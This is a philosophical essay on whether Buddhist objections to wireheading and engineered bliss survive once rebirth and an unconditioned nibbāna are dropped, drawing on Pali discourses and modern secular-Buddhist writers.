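# Do Buddhist objections to wireheading survive without rebirth and a transcendent nibbāna?

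## What is wireheading, and what do naturalized Buddhists leave out?

Wireheading is the production of pleasure or contentment by acting directly on the brain, or on a reward signal, without the activity or change in circumstances that normally causes the feeling. In the standard example, an electrode stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and the person feels happy whatever else is going on in her life. Ruby's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives this narrow sense and also a wider one, which covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things people value. Calling the feeling counterfeit already implies that something is wrong with it, so the narrow sense is better for asking what, if anything, is wrong with wireheading. We can call any means to good feeling that bypasses understanding and conduct a hedonic shortcut. Wireheading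 is the extreme case, though a pill that left its user contented but no wiser or kinder would also count.

Buddhists need not object to brain stimulation itself. In the 2023 essay *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, Baker thinks Buddhists should heartily endorse stimulation during meditation if it helped people see more quickly that they have no self. The dispute is over stimulation that produces the good feeling without the insight.

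Philosophers mostly know the topic through a related case, the experience machine. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a device that gives any experience one wants while one floats in a tank. He used it against welfare hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* specifies that the choice is for life, that other people have the same option, and that on entering one forgets having entered. Someone in the tank may therefore believe that she is writing a great novel when she is not. A wirehead, by contrast, need not believe anything false. She can know where the electrode sits, who fitted it and what the current does, and still feel wonderful. This difference matters greatly to a Buddhist because Buddhism places ignorance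 near the root of suffering. A Buddhist can easily object to a machine that deceives its user, but that objection does not automatically apply to the electrode.

Traditional Buddhists have two objections to any offer of engineered bliss. The first is that the pleasure will end, and another birth with its own suffering will follow. The second is that no pleasure, however long, compares with nibbāna, the goal of the path, which they take to lie outside everything that arises and passes away. Many Buddhists today believe in neither rebirth nor a nibbāna of that kind. "Naturalized Buddhism" here covers all such views, including secular Buddhism. Whether people who hold them can still object to wireheading depends on how much of the older teaching relied on those two beliefs.

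### The vocabulary of the four truths

According to tradition, the Buddha taught the four noble truths in his first discourse, which he gave in northern India around the fifth century BCE. The philosopher Mark Siderits summarizes them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha* entry: there is suffering, it originates, it ceases, and there is a path to its cessation.

Dukkha (Sanskrit duḥkha), the word translated as "suffering", is broader than the English word and does not imply that every moment is painful. Baker lists unsatisfactoriness, dissatisfaction and unease among the other translations. The first discourse lists birth, ageing, sickness and death as dukkha, along with meeting what one dislikes, losing what one holds dear and not getting what one wants. Later tradition sorts dukkha into three kinds, from ordinary pain to the unsatisfactoriness of everything unstable. Siderits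 takes its core to be the existential frustration, alienation and despair that come from finding that everything, oneself included, is transitory.

The second truth traces dukkha to craving, which arises from feeling. Contact between a sense and its object produces a feeling (vedanā), the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience. An emotion is more than a feeling in this sense. Fear, for example, has an unpleasant tone, but it also has an object and an urge to run. Craving (taṇhā) is the grasping kind of desire, whether for sensory pleasure, continued existence or oblivion. An electrode in the pleasure centre acts on feeling, but how this affects craving is a separate question.

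Not every motive is craving. The Buddha taught for forty-five years after his awakening, and he must have wanted to. This seems to conflict with the Buddhist condemnation of desire, but Siderits takes the condemned desire and aversion to be motives coloured by ignorance, which presuppose an "I" for whom the outcome matters. A person without that presupposition can still act for reasons. Baker uses everyday examples to separate painful feeling from dukkha. Hard exercise and blood tests are unpleasant for everyone, yet some people relish the exercise and watch the needle with interest. They feel the unpleasant sensation but do not suffer from it, because they are not averse to it.

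On the Buddhist account, the "I" in question is a mistake. No-self (Sanskrit anātman) is the doctrine that a person is a series of causally linked mental and physical events with no lasting owner. Buddhists commonly compare a person to a chariot, which is just a pole, axle and wheels in the right arrangement. "Chariot" is a handy name for those parts, and "person" is a handy name for those events. Siderits points out that the name "person" is useful, because someone who identifies with her own later stages is less likely to smoke. Problems start when people think the name refers to something beyond the events.

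Rebirth continues the series after death, and karma (literally "action") determines where it is reborn. In the strict version that Siderits attributes to the Buddha, each action done out of desire, aversion or ignorance has a specific pleasant, painful or neutral consequence for the agent, and further births must follow for as long as such action continues.

Nibbāna (Sanskrit nirvāṇa) belongs to the third truth, and the word covers two ideas. One is psychological, that craving ends. The other is a claim about what exists, since traditional Buddhists take nibbāna to be the unconditioned, something that no cause produces and that does not pass away. Love of All Wisdom's *Grappling with impermanence* (2020), a blog essay by the philosopher Amod Lele, explains this claim's consequence for ethics. If everything around us is flawed, then only the end of suffering, in an "unconditioned peace", is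 truly worth seeking, and the finest human life is a monk's. A Buddhist who gives up the unconditioned loses that ranking. She can keep the psychological idea, and with it the fourth truth, the eightfold path, a training in view, thought, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

### Rebirth without a self

The *Milindapañha*, an early Buddhist dialogue, already addresses the worry that without a self, nobody is there to be reborn. King Milinda asks the monk Nāgasena whether the one who is reborn is the same person or someone else. Chadha and Nichols (2026), in *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, quote the reply, "Neither the same, nor someone else." Nāgasena compares this to milk, which turns into curds, then butter, then ghee. These are not the same substance, but each comes from the one before. In his view, the infant Milinda and the grown king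 are related in this way, and so are the king and whoever follows him after death.

In the philosopher Charles Goodman's modern restatement, a person remains the same from one day to the next, in the everyday sense of "same", because of a dense network of causal connections. Rebirth would then need a causal process that carries a large amount of information from a dying being to a new one, with closer links than those between a parent and a child. The links need not be resemblances; brutality in one life could explain timidity in the next. This account is consistent with no-self, but Goodman objects that there is no good reason to believe such a process occurs. If the signal is physical, a defender of rebirth must explain why no scientist has detected it, how it finds one embryo rather than several, and how a fertilized egg stores all the information. If the signal is not physical, it conflicts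 with the strong scientific case that physical events have only physical causes.

Siderits reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He holds that rebirth without a transmigrating self is logically possible but very hard to believe. He adds that the Buddha taught rebirth to advanced monks too, so it was not just a useful story to keep householders moral. Those who drop it are departing from the Buddha's teaching, though they have some precedent, since a number of East Asian Buddhists dropped it long ago.

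Naturalized Buddhists, then, drop rebirth because of the evidence, not because of other Buddhist doctrines. They can still accept no-self, and an argument against wireheading that starts from no-self does not implicitly assume rebirth.

Naturalizing Buddhism reduces karma more than it reduces no-self. Love of All Wisdom's *You still have to naturalize karma* (2026), also by Lele, offers a psychological version in which good actions build good habits, which generally make for happier and more satisfying lives. Lele thinks Buddhists would need something of this sort even if Ian Stevenson and Jim Tucker, psychiatrists who collected children's apparent memories of past lives, had proved that rebirth occurs. In the traditional doctrine, good conduct earns a better next life, and proof that rebirth occurs would not establish this. The naturalized version is believable because it claims only that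 good habits generally make people happier, but that leaves room for exceptions, such as a person with an electrode in her pleasure centre.

### Batchelor, Flanagan and Siderits

The most thorough rewriting of the four truths is by Stephen Batchelor, a British teacher and former monk. In *A Secular Buddhism*, Batchelor (2012) calls rebirth metaphysical rather than false, meaning that nobody can convincingly demonstrate or refute it, and he thinks it is too much at odds with everything else modern people know. Yet he writes that the first discourse, taken as it stands, needs rebirth, because craving can be the origin of the pain of a baby born with cystic fibrosis only if craving is what leads to being born at all. Many modern teachers reply that craving causes only the mental anguish people add to their pain. Batchelor took that view himself in *Buddhism Without Beliefs* (1997), but he now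 thinks it was a mistake, because the discourse defines dukkha as the whole human condition.

Batchelor's own solution is to reverse the order of suffering (dukkha) and craving. In the classical chain of causes, craving arises from feeling, and feeling is part of dukkha, so dukkha gives rise to craving. The four truths become four tasks: to embrace suffering, to let go of the craving that arises in reaction to it, to notice the moments when the reaction stops, and to act from there. On this reading, nibbāna is the stopping of the reaction, and it begins the path, where tradition had put it at the end. In a dialogue in Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, he equates nibbāna with the absence of greed, hatred and confusion, and describes mindfulness as resting in a "nonreactive" space. In *Stephen Batchelor on coming out as a secular Buddhist*, Batchelor (2019) says the aim of practice is the moment-to-moment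 flourishing of human life within the ethics of the eightfold path, rather than a final nirvana.

Batchelor's main objection to craving is therefore that it keeps people off the path, not that it causes suffering, though he grants that it sometimes does. The text he relies on supports the reversal less well than he suggests, because the same chain of twelve links runs on from craving through clinging and becoming to birth, ageing and death. He admits this, and has to treat those later links as speculation added to the teaching. He makes a reasonable historical case, citing a shorter and probably earlier list of six links that explains quarrels and grief without mentioning rebirth. But he also says that nobody can know what the Buddha really meant, so his version has to be judged by whether it works.

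Owen Flanagan, an American philosopher of mind, came to Buddhism as an outsider. He describes his approach in *The Bodhisattva's Brain* (2011) in a piece for Rorotoko, a website where authors present their books. He removes karma, rebirth and nirvana because he thinks secular readers need a philosophy consistent with science. (He calls the first two "hocus pocus".) This leaves a metaphysics of events and processes rather than things, an empiricist theory of knowledge, and an ethics of compassion and loving kindness towards all sentient beings. He thinks contemporary analytic philosophers should find what remains attractive, and he also denies that flourishing is located solely in the head.

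Goodman, who admires Flanagan's project, complained that it leaves out awakening, the state that the whole path is supposed to lead to. A Buddhist who still aims to end craving can compare that goal with wireheading and ask which is better. Flanagan can't make that comparison because he has dropped awakening, so his case against wireheading has to rest entirely on Buddhist ethics and metaphysics.

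Siderits goes furthest on the nature of mind. In the slides for *Buddhist Physicalism?*, a lecture he gave at Oxford on 30 November 2023, he defines physicalism as the thesis that everything that exists is physical. Mental events are then convenient ways of conceptualizing very complex physical arrangements, much as "chariot" is a convenient way of talking about wheels and axles. He grants that this makes karma and rebirth "highly implausible", but he keeps nirvana, understood as the cessation of existential suffering, and the claim that belief in the "I" is the root of that suffering. He published a book of the same title in 2025. According to the review in Tricycle, he argues in it only that a materialist Buddhism is a reasonable option to consider, which is why the title has a question mark.

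Much earlier, in a 2001 article in *Philosophy East and West*, he had argued that rebirth is not crucial to Buddhism's central project, and that someone with only one life has more reason to take suffering seriously because she cannot leave the solution to a later one. This is a good answer to the charge that a single life makes practice pointless, but it helps less against wireheading, since a person in a hurry to be rid of suffering also has more reason to look at shortcuts.

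Chadha and Nichols raise a problem for physicalism. If conscious experiences are only useful fictions, then so is suffering, and it becomes hard to see why anyone should work to end it. The same reasoning would make the wirehead's bliss a fiction. But one can give up rebirth and the unconditioned without accepting Siderits's metaphysics, so we should test an objection to wireheading by removing only those two doctrines.

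A principled objection, as used here, must meet two conditions. It must apply to everyone, whatever they prefer. "I would hate to live like that" is a good reason for the speaker to refuse the electrode, but not for a neighbour who would love it. The objection must also not rest on rebirth or an unconditioned nibbāna, either openly or through a premise that is plausible only if one of them is true. Hidden dependence is harder to notice. For example, "Craving is the origin of suffering" sounds like a psychological claim, but if Batchelor reads the first discourse correctly, it began as a claim about why people are born. The question is whether any Buddhist argument against wireheading meets both conditions and, if one does, whether it owes anything to Buddhism.

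## What is the traditional objection, and which parts of it need rebirth or nibbāna?

Several people in the early Buddhist discourses believe that feeling wonderful is the goal of life. In the Brahmajāla Sutta, the first discourse of the Pali collection, the Buddha goes through sixty-two mistaken views about the self and the world. Five are claims to have found nibbāna here and now. In the first and crudest, a teacher asserts that a self "furnished and supplied with the five strands of sense pleasures" attains supreme nibbāna when it revels in them (Bhikkhu Bodhi's translation, Access to Insight). The five strands are agreeable sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touches.

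Another teacher denies that such a self has reached nibbāna. He argues that sense pleasures are impermanent and bring sorrow, pain and despair when they change. He places nibbāna in the first jhāna, a state of meditative absorption with its own rapture and happiness. The next teacher finds this state coarse because the meditator is still thinking, and prefers the second jhāna, where thinking has stopped. Another objects to the rapture in that state and prefers the third, where happiness remains without rapture. The last objects to that happiness too and places nibbāna in the fourth jhāna, which is neither pleasant nor painful.

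In this discourse, the best-known Buddhist complaint about pleasure, that it doesn't last, comes from someone the Buddha considers mistaken. The Buddha's own complaint is that all sixty-two views come from the agitation of people "immersed in craving", and he adds that holding such views leads to a particular destination after death. He says he is free because he has understood how feelings arise and pass away and does not cling to them. His objection must be to taking a jhāna for the goal, not to the jhānas themselves, since he taught them to his monks. He would therefore also think someone mistaken if an implant gave her the calm of the fourth jhāna and she claimed to have reached nibbāna.

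Thanissaro, the American monk who translated the discourse as *The Brahmā Net*, observes in his introduction that the Buddha asks whether holding each view is a skilful action, not whether the view is defensible. He judges that action by the craving behind it and the destination it leads to. A naturalized Buddhist can keep the part about craving but has to give up the part about destinations, and she can't excuse it as something everyone took for granted at the time. As Thanissaro points out, seven of the sixty-two views deny any life after death, so the Buddha knew the alternative and rejected it.

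### Three kinds of dukkha

Another short discourse in the Pali collection, also on Access to Insight, names three kinds of dukkha but doesn't explain them. They are the suffering of pain, the suffering of change, and the suffering of conditioned things, meaning things that depend on causes. Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, uses the commentaries to work out the differences. The last two are hard to tell apart because both seem to be about impermanence.

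The suffering of pain, which Harris calls explicit suffering, is unpleasant feeling of any sort, such as a stubbed toe, frustration or grief. The commentators extend the term to the causes of such feeling, so a wasp counts as well as its sting. Awakening does not end all suffering of this kind, and the discourses mention the Buddha being ill and having a splinter in his foot.

The suffering of change applies to pleasant feelings. The philosopher Vasubandhu, whom Harris quotes, wrote that an agreeable sensation is "agreeable when it lasts, but suffering in its change." Strictly, the pain that follows a lost pleasure is explicit suffering, but Buddhist authors are inconsistent about which label they give it. The pleasure itself is a problem only to the extent that the person wants it to continue. Someone who enjoys a meal without craving more doesn't suffer when it ends.

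Conditioned suffering is the strangest of the three because it includes even neutral feelings, which don't hurt and whose loss wouldn't hurt. Harris explains this using the last item of the Buddha's list in the first discourse, which sums up suffering as the five aggregates "subject to clinging". The aggregates are body, feeling, recognition, mental factors such as intentions, and consciousness, which together make up a person's whole experience. On this reading, the entire mind is unsatisfactory if it is craving and ignorant, because whatever it is feeling can be replaced by another kind of feeling at any time, and the present moment helps cause later ones. Harris compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you, which is unsatisfactory even on days when nobody makes a threat.

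He also gives a longer example, in which we try to persuade a friend to leave an abusive partner. We can remind her how bad the abuse was (explicit suffering) and that the happy periods always end (the suffering of change). If she replies that the good times still outweigh the bad, we can tell her that she never really enjoys them, because she is always waiting for the next attack. This last objection is about the relationship as a whole, and conditioned suffering is the same kind of objection to a craving mind.

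Suppose a surgeon fits an electrode. It prevents explicit suffering for as long as it works, and also the suffering of change if the current never stops. But conditioned suffering remains, if Harris is right about what it is, because the surgeon has changed what the person feels but not how prone she is to craving, anger and jealousy.

*Raho-Gataka Suttaɱ* (Wisdom Publications, 2000), Bodhi's translation of a discourse, seems to support a wider reading. In it, a monk asks how the Buddha can teach both that feelings are pleasant, painful or neutral and that "Whatever is felt is included in suffering." The Buddha replies that he said the latter with reference to the impermanence of formations, the things that causes put together. His reply does not mention craving and, taken by itself, would make every feeling dukkha, including those of an awakened person. Harris, by contrast, holds that liberated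 people are free of both conditioned suffering and the suffering of change. The two readings have very different consequences for a Buddhist who no longer believes in anything unconditioned.

### Fragile pleasures and craving minds

Harris divides the drawbacks that Buddhists find in pleasure into two kinds, a distinction that applies well to wireheading. Object-related drawbacks come from the world, where pleasant things are hard to get, hard to keep and certain to end. Subject-related drawbacks come from the craving mind and would remain even if we could always get and keep what we wanted.

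The clearest statement of an object-related drawback is in the *Life of the Buddha* by Aśvaghoṣa, a poet of the second century CE. The king has sent a roomful of courtesans to distract his son, the future Buddha, from thoughts of renunciation. The prince replies that he doesn't despise such things, and that he too would delight in them if old age, disease and death did not exist. His reason for turning the women down is that he and they will grow old, not that pleasure is shallow or that he has something better to do.

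Harris places the story of Bhaddiya on the same side. Bhaddiya had been a king before he became a monk, and the other monks overheard him in the forest repeating "what bliss, what bliss". They assumed he missed the palace. He explained to the Buddha that as a king he had posted guards inside and outside his apartments, his city and his district, and had still lived in fear. Now he sat alone under a tree and was afraid of nothing. Harris remarks that, given only what Bhaddiya says, he might have slept soundly in the palace if invincible magical golems had protected his wealth.

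That may concede too much. In the Buddha's closing verse, as translated in Access to Insight's *Bhaddiya Kaligodha Sutta*, the blissful person is one "in whom exist no inner stirrings". This attributes Bhaddiya's bliss to a change in him, which would explain why he felt safer alone in a forest than behind three rings of guards. But he also no longer owned anything worth stealing, so he may have been right to feel safer. The story supports either reading, and the difference matters for wireheading. If pleasure were a problem only because its objects are insecure, good engineering would remove most of the problem, since a reliable electrode is about as secure a source of pleasure as anyone could have. Its owner needs no wealth, has no rivals, and has little for a thief to take.

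Later in the same poem, Aśvaghoṣa offers a subject-related argument, that pleasures satisfy a man full of desires no more than firewood satisfies a fire in the wind. Harris says that, by this logic, a roomful of women whose beauty never faded would be the ultimate torment for a craving person, although the young prince had said he would welcome it. Śāntideva, an eighth-century monk and poet, compares sense pleasure to honey on a razor's edge, and in another early discourse the Buddha describes a starving dog gnawing a bare bone smeared with blood. In each case the enjoyment is real in a way, but it doesn't reduce the craving.

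The most important of these images comes from *Māgaṇḍiya Suttaɱ* (Wisdom Publications, 1995), translated by Bhikkhu Ñāṇamoli and Bhikkhu Bodhi. Māgaṇḍiya, a wandering ascetic, has called the Buddha a "destroyer of growth" for teaching people to restrain their senses. The Buddha asks him to imagine a leper who scratches his sores and burns his body over a charcoal pit, which makes the sores worse but gives him a certain satisfaction. Then a physician cures him. Māgaṇḍiya says the cured man would not envy another leper at the pit, because a healthy man has no need of medicine. If two strong men dragged the cured man back to the fire, he would struggle to get away, though the fire is no hotter than before. The Buddha concludes that the fire was painful all along, and that the leper's damaged faculties gave him "a mistaken perception of it as pleasant". He says people who crave sensual pleasures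 are in the same position.

Harris thinks we misread this image if we treat the scratching as a good outweighed by the infection that follows. He takes the pleasure to be itself a kind of suffering, whatever comes later. The Buddha's talk of mistaken perception supports him. But the translators' notes to the discourse, published online as *Sutta 75*, report a subcommentary with a plainer explanation, which is that sensual pleasures are painful because of their effects, since they arouse painful defilements and bear painful fruit in the future. Harris has since allowed for a view based on effects in *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, where Framarin and Harris (2021) argue that a Buddhist could consistently hold that all pleasure is good in itself and object only to what some pleasures lead to.

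The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the one the Buddha draws from it. It shows that someone can enjoy a thing only because he is ill, and that he would stop wanting it if he recovered. It doesn't show that his enjoyment felt bad at the time. The cured man discovers that the fire burns skin, as it always did, but two people with different nerves can get different feelings from the same fire without either being wrong about what he feels. The remaining objection to such a pleasure is still serious and could apply to the electrode, but it depends on an account of health.

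None of this makes pleasure itself bad. According to *Itivuttaka 44*, an arahant, a person who has completed the path, still has working senses and is "sensitive to pleasure & pain". In Harris's example, an arahant enjoys an apple like anyone else but doesn't go on to crave it, because he doesn't take it for something lasting that could keep him satisfied. In a passage that Framarin and Harris quote, the Buddha says he can sit for seven days and nights "without moving my body or uttering a word", experiencing the peak of pleasure, and asks whether King Bimbisāra of Magadha can do the same. To an observer, he would look much like a wirehead. The traditional Buddhist therefore has to object to how a wirehead's bliss came about, what it leaves unchanged or what follows it, rather than to its being passive or having no outside object.

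### Seven arguments and what they need

The material above, with a few more texts, contains at least seven separate arguments against engineered bliss. An argument depends on rebirth or a transcendent nibbāna if, without that belief, a premise loses its support or the conclusion no longer follows. Several of the arguments have a modest version and a more ambitious one, and one version may depend on a belief that the other doesn't.

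| Argument | What it needs | What a more ambitious version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure ends | Neither | Rebirth, if the pleasure lasts until death |
| It feeds craving | Neither | Rebirth, if the harm includes painful results in later lives |
| It leaves the whole unstable system in place | Neither | The unconditioned, if the system is everything that has causes |
| Heavenly bliss ends in a worse birth | Rebirth | – |
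| It falls short of the unconditioned | The unconditioned | Both, if nibbāna means release after death |
| It rests on delusion | Neither | The unconditioned, if things count as false because they perish |
| It neglects others | Neither | – |

The argument from a worse birth is the easiest to classify because it clearly needs rebirth but not a transcendent nibbāna. In *Mental Absorption (1)* the Buddha describes people who master a jhāna, savour it and long for it. After death they reappear among gods whose lives last one, two, four or five hundred eons, depending on the jhāna. When that time is up, an ordinary person goes to hell, to an animal womb or to the realm of hungry ghosts, while a disciple of the Buddha attains nibbāna directly from heaven. This comes very close to an objection to wireheading, since even the highest bliss, lasting for eons, ends badly for anyone who has not followed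 the path. But the Buddha says the difference between the two people shows "when there is a destination, a reappearing". Without rebirth there is no fall into a worse state, so the argument fails. It does not need a transcendent nibbāna, because anyone would count hell as bad.

In a companion text, *Mental Absorption (2)*, a meditator in the same jhāna regards everything in it as inconstant, stressful and not-self, and is reborn in the Pure Abodes, which ordinary people do not reach. The two discourses describe the same bliss but different attitudes toward it. A naturalized Buddhist may well want to keep that contrast, but the only consequence of it described in this text is another birth.

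Other warnings about pleasure depend on an afterlife less obviously. In *The Shorter Discourse on Taking on Practices*, the Buddha sorts practices by whether they are pleasant or painful now and pleasant or painful later. His example of pleasure now and pain later is a group of ascetics who see no harm in sensual pleasures, take up with women wanderers, and suffer in hell after death. He compares them to the spirit of a sal tree. When a creeper seed falls at the foot of the tree, her friends tell her not to worry, and she enjoys the touch of the first soft tendril around the trunk. Eventually the creeper brings down the tree's great limbs. The comparison also fits harm within a single life, such as a friend's descent into alcoholism. But if we move the ascetics' pain into the present life, the warning becomes a generalization about where indulgence tends to lead, and cases in which indulgence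 does little harm weaken it.

The same discourse also shows a less obvious problem with giving up rebirth. One of the four practices is painful now and pleasant later, as when a person troubled by strong passions lives the holy life "with a tearful face" and is reborn in heaven. For a naturalized Buddhist, who does not assume that rebirth, such a person may simply have had a harder life than a wireheaded neighbour.

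The comparison with nibbāna needs more care, because the word covers both the ending of craving and something unconditioned. In *Kings*, the Buddha says in a verse that sensual or heavenly bliss "isn't worth one sixteenth-sixteenth" of the bliss that comes with the ending of craving.

The verse doesn't mention the unconditioned. It compares two ways a living person can feel, and the Buddha could claim to have experienced both. He tells Māgaṇḍiya about his youth in three palaces and about a delight apart from sensual pleasures that "surpasses even divine bliss", which is why he no longer envies anyone who lives as he once did. His testimony is some evidence that this delight is better than the pleasures of palace life, but he never experienced electrical stimulation of the brain. If the two differ only in how good they feel, a strong enough current might feel better than the delight he describes.

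Traditional Buddhists can rule that out by taking nibbāna to be unconditioned, so that no amount of caused pleasure could match it. This argument needs an unconditioned nibbāna but not rebirth, so long as a person can reach nibbāna while alive. *Itivuttaka 44* also describes a nibbāna "with no fuel remaining", which comes after the arahant's last life, when all becoming ceases. That is an achievement only if becoming would otherwise have continued. If death ends everything for everyone, the arahant and the wirehead both reach this end however they lived. This version of the argument therefore needs both rebirth and an unconditioned nibbāna.

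For most pleasures, the objection that pleasure ends needs neither rebirth nor nibbāna, because meals, affairs and holidays end while the person who enjoyed them is still around to miss them. The suffering of change is the pain that follows when pleasure stops, and somebody has to be there to feel it. If the electrode works until its owner dies, and her death is the end of her, as the naturalized view holds, no pain follows. With rebirth, the series of events that made up the person continues without the electrode. A verse exchange in the *Saṃyutta Nikāya* shows how naturally the traditional argument extends past death. A god enjoying himself with nymphs in a heavenly grove declares that those who have not seen the place do not know bliss. Another deity calls him a fool and reminds him that all formations are impermanent. The warning applies even to a god because he too has a next life to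 worry about.

The claim that pleasure feeds craving is psychological. It rests on the premises that pleasant feeling tends to give rise to craving, that satisfying the craving strengthens it, and that craving is unpleasant to live with. The Buddha appeals to experience to support it. He asks Māgaṇḍiya whether he has ever seen or heard of a king who indulged in sensual pleasures without giving up craving and was still at peace, and neither of them can think of one. A counterexample could overturn this generalization, and whether a person with an electrode would be one is a question of fact. The argument is only about craving, and Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, finds other kinds of wanting that the early texts do not condemn. Rebirth enters only with the subcommentary's "painful fruits" or the further claim that craving leads to another birth, and the harm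 illustrated by the leper's sores depends on neither.

The argument from delusion starts from Māgaṇḍiya's claim that he already has nibbāna. When the Buddha recites a verse calling health the greatest gain and nibbāna the greatest bliss, Māgaṇḍiya rubs his limbs and says that this is that health and that nibbāna, since he is happy and nothing afflicts him. The translators connect his answer with the first of the five false claims in the Brahmajāla Sutta. A wirehead might say much the same thing. The Buddha compares Māgaṇḍiya to a man born blind who has heard that white cloth is beautiful. The man buys a soiled garment from a swindler, puts it on and praises its cleanness. If a physician gave him his sight, he would be furious with the swindler. Māgaṇḍiya, the Buddha says, might likewise see one day that his own mind has cheated him, because he has been clinging only to a body, feelings, perceptions,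 formations and consciousness, which, according to the translators' notes, he had taken for "I" and "mine".

No-self does not depend on rebirth, so this argument needs neither rebirth nor a transcendent nibbāna. It does need no-self to be true and the wirehead to be wrong about it. She may not be wrong, since she could know that the current might fail and not think of the bliss as belonging to a lasting self. A Buddhist could reply that all worldly happiness is false because it perishes, but perishable things are false only by comparison with something that does not perish, and a naturalized Buddhist does not believe in any such thing. A verse translated on Access to Insight comes close to this reply, and it makes the comparison with nibbāna. The Buddha calls what people take to be real "of a false nature and perishable", whereas nibbāna is "not false in nature".

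Concern for others is a fairly small part of the early case. The closest example Framarin and Harris give from the early discourses is a passage in which the Buddha blames the pursuit of sense pleasure for theft, quarrels and war. Those harms come from competition for scarce pleasures, and a wirehead competes with nobody, so this objection doesn't apply to her. The argument that does apply comes mainly from the Mahāyāna, the later movement whose ideal figure, the bodhisattva, works for the awakening of all beings. Harris notes that many Mahāyāna authors, including Śāntideva, describe bodhisattvas as feeling mental pain out of compassion for those who suffer. Śāntideva also praises the joy of giving and of other people's success. Someone whose mood depended only on an electric current would feel neither this pain nor this joy in response to what happened to other people. The argument needs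 neither rebirth nor the unconditioned, because other people suffer and need help in this life.

The remaining complaint is that the electrode changes a feeling but leaves the unstable system in place. On the wide reading, where every feeling is dukkha because it has causes, this complaint needs the unconditioned. Without it, an experienced meditator's contentment is as conditioned as the wirehead's, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. On Harris's narrower reading, the system is a mind that still has craving and ignorance, so a meditator who has got rid of those is better placed. This version needs neither rebirth nor a transcendent nibbāna, but it was stronger when Buddhists combined it with rebirth. Harris quotes the Tibetan commentator Tsongkhapa, who warned that even when no pain is present, "myriad sufferings are just on the verge of arising". A tendency to suffer will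 eventually cause suffering over countless lives, but it may not do so during forty years with a dependable electrode.

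## Without rebirth, does the aim of ending suffering rule out any shortcut?

If death is the end of a person, it is also the end of her suffering. The philosopher Jan Westerhoff thinks this view of death is a problem for naturalized Buddhism as a whole, whether or not anyone mentions electrodes. Westerhoff (2017), in *Buddhism without Reincarnation?*, asks what the four noble truths would amount to if death were the end. Amod Lele's essay *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (2017) quotes the central passage, which contains this argument:

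1. The central goal of the Buddhist path is the complete and permanent end of dukkha.
2. The mind depends on the living body, and nothing of it continues after the body dies.
3. Death therefore ends a person's dukkha completely and permanently.
4. So the cessation in the third noble truth would simply be death, and the path in the fourth would be to bring death about.
5. Training in ethics, meditation and wisdom would be unnecessary.
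6. No Buddhist can accept this, so at least one of the premises is false.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a set of premises by deriving something unacceptable from them, so Westerhoff is not recommending anyone's death. He expects every Buddhist to reject the conclusion and wants them to do so by rejecting the claim that the mind ends with the body.

A "central" goal need not be the only one, so the three trainings are unnecessary only if nothing else they achieve matters. Westerhoff seems to make this assumption when he compares practice with death for a naturalized Buddhist. In a sentence that Lele quotes in *Beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), Westerhoff writes that practice brings "a reduced amount of suffering", whereas death removes all of it, and that it is hard to see why practice should be more attractive.

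Whether the awakening reached through practice removes all dukkha, as death would without rebirth, depends on what counts as dukkha. If all painful feeling counts, then the Buddha still had some after his awakening, when he had a splinter in his foot. If only pain met with aversion counts, as in Baker's *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?* (2024), then an awakened person has none. But then awakening and death end dukkha equally well, and awakening is much harder to reach.

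Westerhoff extends the argument from one's own suffering to everyone's. A Mahāyāna Buddhist wants to free all beings from suffering, so she has a reason to stay alive and help them. Yet if death ends each being's dukkha, the same reasoning seems to justify killing them. Lele says the ideal long-term goal would then be the extinction of all life on earth. Some classical Indian texts mention a group called the Saṃsāramocakas, "liberators from saṃsāra" (the cycle of rebirth), who supposedly killed living beings to free them. Lele (2019), in *A Buddhist argument against rebirth*, cautions that we know of them only through their opponents and that they may never have existed. Western philosophers raise the same difficulty for anyone whose sole moral aim is to reduce suffering, and it would apply equally to an AI system instructed only to do that.

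### A device in place of death

Suppose a surgeon can fit a device that removes all suffering from that day until the wearer dies. We can say that a person has reached the permanent end of dukkha at a given time if no dukkha occurs from then on in the series of events that makes her up. If there is rebirth, only awakening achieves this. Neither the device nor death does, because suffering resumes in the next life. If there is no rebirth, the device removes suffering for the rest of this life and nothing comes afterwards, so the wearer has reached the goal.

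The path then becomes one method among several, and a person whose only aim was to end dukkha would compare them on cost, speed and reliability. Such a person would choose an operation that took an afternoon over thirty years of meditation that might not work.

The device has to do more than the electrode, which left its owner prone to craving. It must remove whatever a naturalized Buddhist counts as dukkha. (If she counts every feeling that has a cause, no living person could reach the goal, with or without a device.)

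Westerhoff's version of the argument works because its conclusion is intolerable. The conclusion of the wireheading version is that people should wear a device that ends their suffering and leaves them alive, at home with their families and able to work. That is much less obviously intolerable, and many would accept the device gladly. A naturalized Buddhist therefore can't dismiss it as absurd, and an explanation of what is wrong with choosing death may not apply to choosing the device.

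### Bringing rebirth back

Westerhoff's solution is to keep rebirth. He proposes that Buddhists first carefully analyze their doctrines of mental continuity, rebirth and karma, and then look for compatible positions in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. If this succeeded, it would rule out both death and the device as shortcuts, since neither would stop the series. This solution would not require karma. Lele grants that any kind of rebirth, even one unrelated to how people have behaved, might make suicide futile. The same would be true of a device that stops working when its wearer dies.

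Lele commends the proposal's boldness but compares it to creation science, which tries to reconcile the biblical creation story with scientific evidence. He thinks both are what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called degenerating research programmes, which predict no new facts and accumulate anomalies. The comparison is fair about the method, because Westerhoff would start from the doctrine and then search for theories to fit it. It is less fair about the evidence, because the age of the earth is settled, while philosophers still disagree about what consciousness is. But that disagreement is far from being evidence that a mind survives its brain, and Lele is right that such evidence is thin.

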